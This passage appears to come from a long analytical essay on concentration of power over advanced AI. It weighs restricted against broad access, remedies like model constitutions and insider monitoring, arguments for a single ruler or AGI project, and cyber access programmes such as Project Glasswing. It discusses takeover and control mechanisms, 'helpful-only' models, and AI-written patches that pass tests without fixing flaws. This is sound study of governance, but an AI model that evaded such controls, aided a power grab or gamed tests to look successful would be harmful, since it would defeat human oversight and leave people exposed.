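In the earlier invented example of misuse, the chance of at least one catastrophe was about 1 per cent a year with a billion users and safeguards that stopped 99 per cent of attempts. With 50 users, it was almost zero. If abuse of power by those 50 would be as harmful as a catastrophe caused by misuse, then restricting access is safer only if it adds less than about one percentage point to the yearly risk of such abuse.

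With broad access and no safeguards, the yearly risk of misuse is about 63 per cent. Restricting access could add almost 63 percentage points of risk from the small group that has it and still be safer than broad access without safeguards.

A company's staff could abuse their position even if the public had access too, so only the risk that restriction adds should count against it. If insiders had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing power when the public has a similar model, and a 1.2 per cent chance when it doesn't, restriction would add 0.7 percentage points of risk. If it also cut the risk of public misuse by one percentage point, it would be slightly safer overall.

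Better safeguards weaken the case for restricting access. If they stopped 99.9 per cent of attempts, the threshold would fall to about 0.1 points. With open weights, where safeguards do little, it would be closer to 63 points.

The higher figure is also less reliable, because it assumes that each user's chance of causing a catastrophe is known to be one in a billion. If there is instead only a one-in-ten chance that the model makes a catastrophe feasible at all, the risk without safeguards is about 10 per cent, so the threshold is about 10 points. With safeguards, the threshold stays close to one point under either assumption. The case for restricting a model that already has good safeguards is therefore weak, unless the added danger from insiders is very small.

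People will disagree about whether the two harms are equal. If abuse by the group would be ten times as bad as the other harm, the threshold falls from one point to a tenth of a point. 80,000 Hours gives reasons to think that rule by such a group would be unusually hard to end. A government run by AI could keep pursuing a dictator's aims after the dictator died, and its subjects would have no labour to withhold. But an engineered disease could kill billions, whereas a new ruler might leave most people alive and even prosperous. Anyone who expects concentrated control to turn out well will set the threshold higher.

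The same arithmetic supports sharing the capability with institutions that can check the group. If 5,000 people in courts, legislatures, audit bodies and rival firms also had it, and each had the original one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe, they would add about 0.0005 percentage points to the annual risk. If each were a thousand times as dangerous, they would add about half a percentage point. Sharing would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of abuse by more than the risk it added.

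No one can measure the risk that a small group would abuse exclusive access to AI this powerful, because no group has yet had it. Weighing that risk against the risk of misuse under wider access therefore can't settle whether to restrict a particular model. But even with strong evidence of misuse, a developer or government still needs to consider the risk of abuse before it decides.

### Remedies and their weak points

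Developers can publish rules for how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its models. One of the "red-line principles" in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is that nobody should ever use the company's models to facilitate severe harms such as crimes against humanity. Publishing the rules lets outsiders look for gaps in them. It also lets employees who are ordered to train a model differently see that the company is breaking its word.

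But the company writes the rules and can change them, and publishing a rule doesn't prove that a model follows it. Published rules may also leave some models out. Anthropic's constitution applies to its general-access models, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that some models for specialised uses don't fully fit it. Outsiders most need to know the rules for the models with the most restricted capabilities.

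A second proposal would let AI refuse to help a small group take power. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review essay, quotes a passage on this from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, the passage says, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". To judge legitimacy, Claude is meant to consider whether the process is fair and open and whether the resulting power would remain subject to checks.

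If AI models reliably refused to help seize power, replacing people with AI would no longer remove the check that people's consent had provided. However, a company can retrain a model in a way that it can't retrain the consciences of soldiers or employees. Some developers also keep "helpful-only" versions, which follow any instruction, for internal work. And much of the work involved in seizing power looks like ordinary administration, so a model that handles one task at a time may have no reason to refuse.

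Even a sincere and well-informed model would face hard cases, such as a disputed election in which both sides say they are defending the constitution. If one company's model ran most of a government, its refusal to help could paralyse the lawful side, and the company that trained its judgement would have a good deal of power over the outcome. Some researchers would rather train AI to follow the law, which is more definite. That would help against plotters who break the law, but much less against those who can rewrite it.

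Monitoring how insiders use AI would address exclusive access more directly. 80,000 Hours suggests close monitoring inside the leading companies and limits on who may use helpful-only models. A company might, for example, keep records that no executive could delete and require two people to approve certain uses. These measures should work well against a rogue employee but would do little to stop a chief executive who appoints the monitors, unless some of the monitors answer to an outside body.

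Outside monitors need to see things that companies want to keep secret, as METR found when Anthropic redacted much of its most informative evidence. Protecting whistleblowers could help some of this information get out, but a company that automates its research will have fewer people each year who know what is going on. It would be sensible to set up outside monitoring while companies still have large human staffs.

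Sharing the capability with several institutions also has weaknesses. Each new holder is another target for theft. A court or legislature may lack the staff to use the capability well, and a supplier can set conditions on it or withdraw it. Contracts between AI companies and governments could protect both sides by limiting what either may do, but one side may be strong enough to ignore the limits. Such limits are also a poor check on a government if the supplier can't withstand the consequences of insisting on them. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense over using the company's models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic sued.

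Some remedies would mainly change who could take over. 80,000 Hours warns that more government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for government officials to do so. Inspections could have this effect if the inspectors reported only to the president. If they also reported to the legislature and the courts, those bodies would at least be able to object if the president misused the findings.

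## The case for putting a few people or one project in charge

Some people think a small group with the best AI might rule well even if nobody could check it, or at least that the alternatives are worse. The remedies for concentrated power assume that such a group would be dangerous. One argument for the group is that most people mean well, and someone whose power was completely secure would have little reason to be cruel. Another is that a single national or allied project could build superintelligence more carefully than competing companies can.

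### What secure power might do to a ruler

The fullest argument about character comes from LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), Seth Herd imagines one person in sole control of a superintelligence (ASI) that follows instructions. Herd wrote it alongside a debate with another user, cousin_it, who expects rule by a few people with obedient AI to go terribly. Herd would prefer that nobody build superintelligence until people understand it better, but doubts they will wait and thinks concentrated power may be the least bad option left.

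Rulers have often behaved horribly, and Herd blames this mostly on their circumstances. Many monarchs and their families risked death or torture if they lost the throne, which gave them a reason to crush rivals. Rulers also wanted other people's labour and land. Russian nobles would have become poor if they had freed their serfs, and Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the Congolese for rubber. Much of the remaining harm came from bad information. A Soviet regional party chief promised Khrushchev he could triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled it for years. Herd thinks mismanaged famines killed perhaps ten times as many people as dictators' malice did.

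A superintelligence would change these circumstances. Nobody could overthrow its owner, machines would do the work, and an honest and extremely able adviser would answer any question. Making everyone else rich would cost the ruler almost nothing. A ruler with even slightly more goodwill than ill will towards other people would do it, and Herd thinks nearly everyone has that much. Another LessWrong post, *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, suggests that AI could create such abundance that most people might be all right even under a dictator.

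Herd also claims that secure power "probably purifies". A ruler with nothing to fear would hear critics, ask the AI whether they had a point, and become a better person over decades or centuries.

Nobody has ever had power like this, so Herd has to argue from psychology, and admits that the psychological evidence is indirect. The historical evidence is thin too. Herd's claims about late Russian serfdom come entirely from asking two AI models. If past rulers are a poor guide to a perfectly secure one, as Herd says, their record can't show that such a ruler would improve.

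### Where the 1 to 10 per cent comes from

Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 per cent, and the chance of a truly horrible one at 1 to 10 per cent. The second range is mainly a guess about how likely the people best placed to control AGI are to be extreme sadists or to lack all empathy. Replying to critics, Herd guessed that under 1 per cent of people are like that, but accepted that they are over-represented among the powerful. If the share is 1 per cent, the top of Herd's range would mean they are ten times as common among likely rulers as among people in general. Herd calls the uncertainty large and has found no better evidence in either direction.

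The two ranges add up to 100 per cent, which leaves no room for outcomes that are bad without being horrible. Yet Herd lists several ways a ruler who isn't a sadist could do great harm. The ruler might never accept that some AIs can suffer, might want a universe that most people would find empty or brutal, or might use mind control to win adoration. Herd must either include all of these outcomes in the 1 to 10 per cent or count some of them as good. Anyone who thinks a mistaken ruler is much more likely than a sadistic one would need a higher figure.

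Even a 10 per cent risk might look tolerable next to the dangers of wide access. In the earlier invented example, a billion users with good safeguards ran a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe each year, which adds up to more than 10 per cent within eleven years. But survivors could rebuild after most catastrophes, whereas nobody could vote out a sadist who had a superintelligence.

Herd thinks a small cooperative group would be safer than one person, because averaging its members' wishes would remove most of the risk of horrible values. Suppose each of five members independently has a 5 per cent chance of being a sadist. The chance of a sadistic majority is only about 0.1 per cent, but the chance of at least one sadist is about 23 per cent, which is the relevant figure if any member could push out the others. Herd's claim therefore depends on an AI that would refuse to help one member against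 the rest. OpenAI's founders had a similar worry about one member gaining power over the others when Musk asked for control.

### Why Herd fears many holders more

Herd prefers one ruler as much because of the dangers of sharing control as because of hopes about human nature. This preference applies only to AI that could take over, invent superweapons or quickly build still better AI. Until such AI exists, Herd favours broad access, including to open-weight models.

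If most people had AI that could invent weapons, defenders would need an answer to every new kind of attack, including ones nobody had foreseen. The alternative is to stop people from developing the weapons. As factories and computing sites get smaller and easier to hide, that would require something like Bostrom's universal surveillance, which would bring back the concentrated power that sharing AI was supposed to prevent. Herd thinks it might be no safer if only a few rivals had powerful AI, because the first to strike could win everything and the most vicious would be the most willing to strike.

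Cousin_it replies that threatening the whole world gets harder over time, since everyone else's technology improves too. Someone's AI could cure a virus made in a basement, and police drones could shoot down an assassin's drone. This reply is stronger for software than for disease, where defences take longer. But Herd's argument requires attackers to have a permanent advantage in some area that matters, and nobody knows whether they will.

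Herd's account also has a gap. Before anyone can hold power securely, they have to win it, and Herd expects those in the lead to sabotage other projects. The contest to become the only ruler is therefore the kind of struggle that Herd says favours bad people and makes them worse. Herd accepts that the transition could be rough, but thinks it would be rougher if the competition went on.

There may also be ways to prevent superweapons without a single ruler. Herd mentions the possibility of jointly run surveillance, with encryption and publicly verifiable AI systems that answer security questions without revealing other information. If that worked, there would be much less reason to accept a single ruler.

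### Bad selection, flattery and permanent mistakes

Herd grants that powerful people are "modestly worse than average" in temperament, but expects centuries of safety to outweigh this. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* points out that many of the ways power becomes concentrated, such as coups, favor worse people. A ruler who had just won a ruthless contest would start with enemies and perhaps crimes to justify.

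A commenter on the essay objected to explaining cruelty by incentives, arguing that most people could sometimes gain by hurting someone weaker, and that decent people don't do it. Herd answered that profit would no longer matter once a superintelligence could produce everything. That addresses greed for goods, but a ruler might still want things that more production can't provide, such as revenge, worship, obedience to a religion, or sex with people who don't want it.

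Leopold II's rule shows how hard it is to settle this from history. Herd thinks Leopold mistreated the Congolese because he wanted rubber. Cousin_it notes that he treated Belgians well, and thinks the difference was how much power each group had. The case fits both explanations, because the Belgians had a parliament and the Congo had rubber. Cousin_it's example of India is more useful. He says that famines killed many millions there under British rule and stopped with independence. If so, a lack of information may not have been the main cause, since the new rulers also had to answer to the people who would go hungry.

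Herd's argument depends heavily on the ruler having an honest AI adviser. Herd thinks the ruler would have to ask for flattery explicitly and would remember having asked, which makes self-deception harder. But Herd concedes in a footnote that people avoid those who raise painful questions, and that this tendency will lead rulers to tell their AI to flatter them. Cousin_it doubts that a ruler would accept an AI that argued back, and cites the US government's demand that Anthropic's models not restrict it.

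A kind and well-informed ruler can still be wrong. Herd expects most people who reflect for long enough to arrive at something like "libertarian utilitarianism", which roughly means leaving others free and making them happy while keeping plenty for their own projects. That is a very specific view for everyone to converge on, and thoughtful people have spent whole lifetimes on such questions and reached very different conclusions. If a single ruler settled on the wrong answer, there would be no successor from another party to reverse it.

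Forethought estimated that having between 10,000 and a million powerholders would give the best chance of a nearly ideal future, assuming they differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do. Although the estimate is narrow and speculative, it is far above one. It also leaves out unfairness and bad selection, and including them would probably raise it.

Finally, people could live well under Herd's ruler without having agreed to the arrangement. Herd jokes that we might have to celebrate "Samday" every week for a decade or a millennium. Nobody could refuse even this harmless-sounding demand, and people's comfort would last only as long as the ruler's goodwill. Citizens who can remove a government have some protection even when it stops caring about them. Herd partly recognises this, writing that it would be much better if a democratic process directed the group in control.

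### The case for one project

A government project would at least begin under such a process. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for one in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. As of December 2026, the companies are still separate and competing, though his deadline has not passed.

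Aschenbrenner thought that "random CEOs" should not command what would be the world's most powerful weapon. He argued that democratic governments already control armies and nuclear weapons, and that constitutions, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders have long kept that power in check. By contrast, he wrote, the special governance structures of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested".

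Others now make similar demands. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) argues that the public should own these companies because oligarchs shouldn't control a weapon of mass destruction.

Security is the most practical reason for government involvement. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, gives a measure that is easier to check in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), using a scale of five security levels from the research organisation RAND. No company then met the third level, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal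 insiders. Resisting a determined state takes the fourth or fifth level.

At those levels, researchers might have to work in windowless rooms without their own phones or laptops, disclose their finances and drug habits, and get permission to attend a conference abroad. Belfield thinks companies won't adopt these measures unless the government requires them of their competitors too, since they would slow research and drive staff away.

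A single project might also be able to stop more easily, because it would have no close domestic rivals. Aschenbrenner wanted developers to be able to use some of their lead to solve safety problems, but competing companies could do this only if they coordinated.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how such pauses might work, without taking a position on whether to centralise. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, much as workers at Toyota can stop the production line by pulling a cord. Keeping it halted would require approval from increasingly senior people. The developers would also have to show a board of technical experts that it was safe to continue before and after the main training, before using the model internally, and before giving it new permissions. Each step would need more than a simple majority of the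 board, and Congress would give the board its powers.

These rules would be easier to keep inside one project because no domestic rival could gain by having weaker ones, though foreign rivals still could. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that fear of being overtaken may lead the project to accept inconclusive tests, and that very advanced models may become possible to train before anyone can make a watertight safety case for them.

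### Bringing in allies

Belfield would rather have the United States build the most advanced AI with its allies and the leading companies. People often call this idea "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory, but Belfield prefers the programme that built the F-35 fighter. CERN's research has little military use, whereas the F-35's partners had to share costs and sensitive technology under American leadership. (The F-35 also became notorious for delays and overspending, as Belfield admits.)

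Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. He ranks the allied project first for legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and preventing misuse. He rates a national project as the most secure, and private projects as the most feasible because they already exist. These rankings are his judgements, and the proposal assumes that building better AI will keep requiring enormous computing power. If methods that need less computing power worked, there would be less reason to pool money and chips.

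Allies have bargaining power because companies in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are essential to the chip supply chain. An adversary might also fear a surprise attack less if Washington had to persuade partners first. But Belfield expects the US government to make the final decisions, with allies able to object or leave. The original Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent, because Britain and Canada handed over research and scientists, and the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war.

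### The case against a merger

In *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), Davidson and Hadshar ask what would happen if the West merged its AGI projects or closed all but the leading one. They conclude, with a lot of uncertainty, that having a single project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

Davidson and Hadshar agree that Western companies would race less if their projects merged into one. But China might speed up in response, so the American lead might not grow. Washington might also find it harder to pause, since it would have justified the merger by the need to win. A single project would have fewer points of entry for a thief and more money to defend them, but it would attract more serious attacks, and sooner. Davidson and Hadshar think the government could instead provide or require strong security for several projects.

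Their main worry is the loss of competition. A single project would have no Western rivals to expose hidden loyalties in its models. Competing developers also have to sell good models to keep up, which gives other people access to capable AI. The designers of a single project could keep some of these benefits, for instance by letting many companies adapt and sell its models. But the project's leaders could reverse that policy, whereas a company that stops competing loses its customers.

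In a challenge posted in the comments, one reader applied Bostrom's urn to AI developers. Each project that builds AGI draws a ball, and one AI that escapes control could be enough for disaster. If each project had a 5 per cent chance of producing such an AI, the risk would be 5 per cent with a single project and about 23 per cent with five independent ones. The same calculation applies to theft. If a spy had a 50 per cent chance of stealing the model from a single project, but only a 33 per cent chance against each of three, the chance of at least one theft would still be higher with three projects, at about 70 per cent.

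A commenter in the thread made the reverse argument, that "one good apple saves the bunch". A careful developer might discover how to control advanced AI and share the method, or publish evidence alarming enough to change everyone's behaviour. If each of five projects had a 40 per cent chance of finding a method, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 92 per cent.

Both calculations treat the projects as independent, which they aren't if they all use similar techniques. More importantly, the calculations measure different things. The risk of disaster matters most if one uncontrolled AI can do irreparable harm despite the safe ones around it. The chance of a discovery matters only if developers share it in time, and the first commenter noted how rarely companies had given rivals commercially valuable safety research. Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of an AI takeover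 below 10 per cent, lower than many people who work on the problem, so they worry more about human rulers. One participant who favoured several projects later became more concerned about racing, and concluded that two would probably be better than one or six.

Another commenter had been drafting a similar post but gave up, because the president would choose who ran the project and might choose someone careless. The case for a merger therefore depends heavily on the character of one appointee.

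A government could also protect secrets and keep a technological lead without owning the industry. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* points out that private companies developed electricity, steel and computing, all of which armies depend on, while governments were mostly customers. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues more generally that nuclear analogies are misguiding AI policy.

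### Who could remove the people in charge

The ruler in Herd's argument is secure by definition. If anybody could remove the ruler, the ruler would again fear losing power and so have the motive for cruelty. Herd therefore can't add elections or a court with real powers as a safeguard without giving up part of the reason for expecting the ruler to be kind.

Supporters of a government project rely on being able to remove the people in charge. Aschenbrenner's checks include generals who refuse illegal orders, but an army of obedient AI could operate without them. Secrecy weakens other checks. Belfield describes how the wartime government hid the Manhattan Project's funding from the Cabinet, the vice president and Congress, so none of them could object to it.

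Hastings-Woodhouse's board could stop an unsafe training run, but it would have no say in how the government used a safe model. The proposal deliberately limits the board to technical safety, partly to keep the board itself from becoming too powerful, and leaves others to address the wider danger of concentrated power. A president could therefore follow every safety rule and still use the AI against opponents.

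Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is the most detailed plan for limiting the controllers' power. It proposes an organisation of nine founding countries, modelled on Intelsat, originally an intergovernmental satellite organisation. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to settle ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or setting the values it must follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

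The other members could block a major decision, but with at most 48 per cent of the votes they could not pass one without the United States. Enforcing the treaty counts as a major decision, so the United States could veto enforcement against itself. To guard against this, Forethought relies on physical controls, giving every founder's leaders access to switches that shut down the data centres. If the technology allowed it, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and nobody could use the weights without the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

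| Arrangement | Who decides | Who could stop or remove them |
|---|---|---|
| One ruler (Herd) | The ruler | Nobody |
| US government project (Aschenbrenner) | The US government | Voters, Congress, courts and the armed forces, while they can still refuse |
| Project with a safety board (Hastings-Woodhouse) | The board on technical safety, the government on use | The board, the president or staff could halt training; nobody new could stop political misuse |
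| Allied partnership (Belfield) | Mainly the US government | Allies and companies could withdraw |
| International project (Forethought) | The United States on ordinary matters, a two-thirds vote on major ones | Founders could block major decisions, shut down data centres or withhold their part of the weights |
| Several companies (Davidson and Hadshar) | Each company, under regulation | Regulators, with rivals able to expose abuses |

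These powers are strongest before the AI exists. An ally's threat to withhold chips is effective while the project still needs them, but much less so once a superintelligence is running on American soil. Sutskever and Brockman made the same point to Musk about their own threat to resign. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice if progress is fast enough. The project's rules for voting and shutdown would then serve as a constitution for people who had never joined.

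Herd's conclusion could hold even if every institution in the table failed. It requires that the superintelligence obeys, that attackers have too great an advantage for any wide distribution of AI to last, and that the winner means well and continues to. If weapons turn out to be manageable, there is no reason to accept even a 1 per cent chance of permanent tyranny.

The case for one project can hold without exceptionally virtuous leaders, as long as people outside the project can still overrule them. It also assumes that a merger would create a real lead over China and that regulation couldn't slow several companies down. Davidson and Hadshar doubt these last two assumptions. Forethought's draft treaty postpones the final arrangements until no later than five years after AGI. By then, the other founders may have little to bargain with except their switches and their share of the weights.

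## How companies choose trusted users, and how long a restriction lasts

AI companies already limit access to a trusted few on a small scale. They decide which outsiders may use their most capable models, what those people must prove first, and when everyone else gets access. So far they have done this mostly in cybersecurity, to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally good model. The value of this head start depends on how long it lasts and how much defenders fix before it ends.

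### Lending the tool and keeping the file

Toby Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, set out the theory behind these programmes when there were few examples to describe. At the time, AI researchers were mostly arguing about which models to publish and which to keep secret. Shevlane, then at Oxford, pointed out that although a model is a file people can copy, they can also use it without having the file. A developer can therefore keep the file on its own servers, let people use the model over the internet, and limit what they can do with it.

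Publishing part of the file doesn't work nearly as well. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive output, so they released it without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. The chatbot was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it however they liked. The researchers also couldn't take the chatbot back after releasing it.

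Structured access limits both how people use an AI system and how they modify it. To limit use, a developer can leave dangerous material out of the model's training or vet customers. The developer also stops users from altering or copying the system to escape those limits. Without these safeguards, limits on use would have little effect, because anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to add what the developer left out.

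Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI ran on its own servers and offered to approved users from 2020. OpenAI generally allowed uses such as extracting keywords from a passage, banned spam, and decided case by case on some others, such as writing social media posts. If a use turned out badly, OpenAI could change the rules or cut the user off.

Companies in 2026 follow much the same procedure, with higher stakes. They test a new model, and if it has a dangerous skill, they withhold the model or block the skill. They then select and verify some users, watch what those users do, and admit more people over time. Shevlane wanted to keep dangerous capabilities out of general circulation, but the companies treat their restrictions as temporary because they expect others to build the same capabilities soon.

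### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos

The best-documented case began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company did not plan to release to the public. Mythos was a general-purpose model, but it programmed so well that it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people.

Within a few weeks, Anthropic had used Mythos to find thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Mythos also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's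 servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine. Mythos needed almost no human guidance.

An attacker could use the same skill to break in. Anthropic did not yet have filters it trusted to prevent that, so it gave the model only to organisations that maintain important software. Ordinary customers couldn't use the model, even for unrelated work.

The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted the reasoning the same day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. But in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic withheld the details others would need to check its claims.

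Some outside evidence supports Anthropic's position. Anthropic's May update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks. But Anthropic also acknowledged there that many public models could already find large numbers of flaws. Its restriction mainly withheld Mythos's advantage in finding the most sophisticated flaws and in turning flaws into working attacks.

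### Who got in

Anthropic named eleven partners at the launch, all based in the United States. They were the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, about three times what OpenAI later charged for GPT-6.2 Astra.

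Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledged on 2 June that power, water, healthcare and communications companies were poorly represented in this first group. The company then added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

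That measure makes sense if the goal is to protect as many people as possible while admitting few users. When the maintainer of a popular program fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people Anthropic would never admit. But a hospital that runs its own software would score badly, and so would the national grid of a country with ten million people, however much its citizens would suffer in an attack.

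Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. They had good commercial reasons to. Early use of Mythos could help CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, outdo competitors without it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services, so Anthropic was judging the trustworthiness of its own business partners. This doesn't show that Anthropic chose any of them as a favour, since they maintain much of the world's software.

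Anthropic did not think it had selected enough users. In June, when about 200 organisations had the most advanced cybersecurity capabilities, it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need them.

### What an applicant has to prove

By October, Anthropic had replaced invitations with published requirements. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. The lowest, Defense Access, covers work such as investigating break-ins and checking whether a suspected flaw is real. An independent researcher can apply with a passport or other official photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

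Red Team Access also permits simulated attacks, which organisations use to test their defences. Only organisations can apply. Each can have at most 75 users and must confirm that it carries out background checks. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services and evidence of recent work.

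Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. It allows 25 users, and Anthropic and the US government review each application together. Anthropic placed the existing members of Project Glasswing in this tier, so the organisations it had picked in the spring got the fewest restrictions.

Anthropic normally keeps approved users' data so that it can look for misuse, and it may narrow or withdraw their access at any time if it sees a violation. The need for monitoring also limits who can join. Amazon's Bedrock service did not yet support human review of automated safety warnings, so only Bedrock customers with a special exemption could take part.

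The published requirements are an improvement for small applicants, who can now find out what they need to show. An applicant who fails may reapply after seven days, although Anthropic will also decide the new application.

### What defenders fixed

Project Glasswing's partners found flaws quickly. By late May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 that they or Anthropic considered high or critical in severity. Mozilla tested Mythos on its Firefox browser and fixed 271 flaws in one version, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier.

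Nobody outside can count all of the partners' fixes. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and patch flaws in their own products without adding them to Anthropic's public list, as Patrick Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out. The list covers open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself and whose maintainers are often volunteers. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for flaws of all severities:

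| Stage | Number by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, reviewed the results and presented them as a failure. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity counted 217 flaws that Anthropic had marked as fixed and 4,866 more that it had reported to maintainers. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (Garrity, VulnCheck, 2026) adds that Anthropic had recorded only 15 new fixes since early September, while its total findings had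 grown by almost 12,000.

The figure of 217 understates the fixes, because Anthropic knew of 629 patches but had marked only 217 of those flaws as fixed in its detailed ledger. The ledger also understates the recent pace of patching. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) noted in September that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws. By that count, about 200 patches arrived over the next two months, rather than 15.

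Still, maintainers had patched only about 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them. At roughly 26 patches a week, they would need more than three years to work through the other 4,458 reports. It may take less time because many reports were recent, and some were wrong or described flaws that somebody had already found.

Weeding out those reports also takes work. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that the project had published by early November, it rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity and had yet to assess nine. Anthropic's claim that 94.2 per cent of findings are real applies only to those that outside firms reviewed. The figure also includes flaws that someone had already reported and bugs that a maintainer sees no reason to fix.

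Claude's severity ratings also make the work look more urgent than it is. Garrity found that, of the flaws both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent.

By May, Anthropic had concluded that the bottleneck for defenders was verifying and fixing flaws rather than finding them. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down. In October, Anthropic offered projects free scans, with maintainers able to check the findings themselves (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). This gets reports to willing projects sooner but leaves more of the checking to people who were already short of time.

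AI can write patches, but early results on difficult flaws are discouraging. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested a ChatGPT model and a Claude model with trusted-user access on six serious and complex flaws. Both models rarely fixed a flaw completely while keeping the rest of the program working as before. Their patches often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, or passed the tests without removing the cause. The flaws were chosen to be hard, so the results don't show how well the models fix routine ones, but they suggest that maintainers still need to check the patches.

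Organisations that control their own code have moved much faster. Anthropic reported that customers using Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. A head start is therefore most useful to organisations that can pay people to fix the flaws a model finds.

It is hard to tell how many attacks Project Glasswing prevented. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the main public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, and knew of attackers exploiting only two. Garrity sees this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. It could also mean that maintainers fixed the flaws before attackers found them, as the project intended.

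### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI vets Daybreak's users in much the same way. But while Anthropic had withheld an entire model, OpenAI already sold GPT-5.5 to the public, and at first it gave vetted defenders a version with fewer guardrails for hunting bugs, studying malicious software and working out how attacks had happened.

The programme then grew quickly. Mascellino (2026), in *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws*, reports that OpenAI fully released the specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber in June. In August, according to TechRadar, OpenAI split Daybreak into Blue and Red tiers and introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber for approved users only. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*, reports that the higher tier got the more advanced model, so OpenAI too was now ranking its trusted users.

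On 5 November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced another model, trained to stay within the scope a researcher sets. This adds a limit that vetting can't provide, because even if an honest user asks for a test of one company's network, a model that works largely on its own could stray into someone else's.

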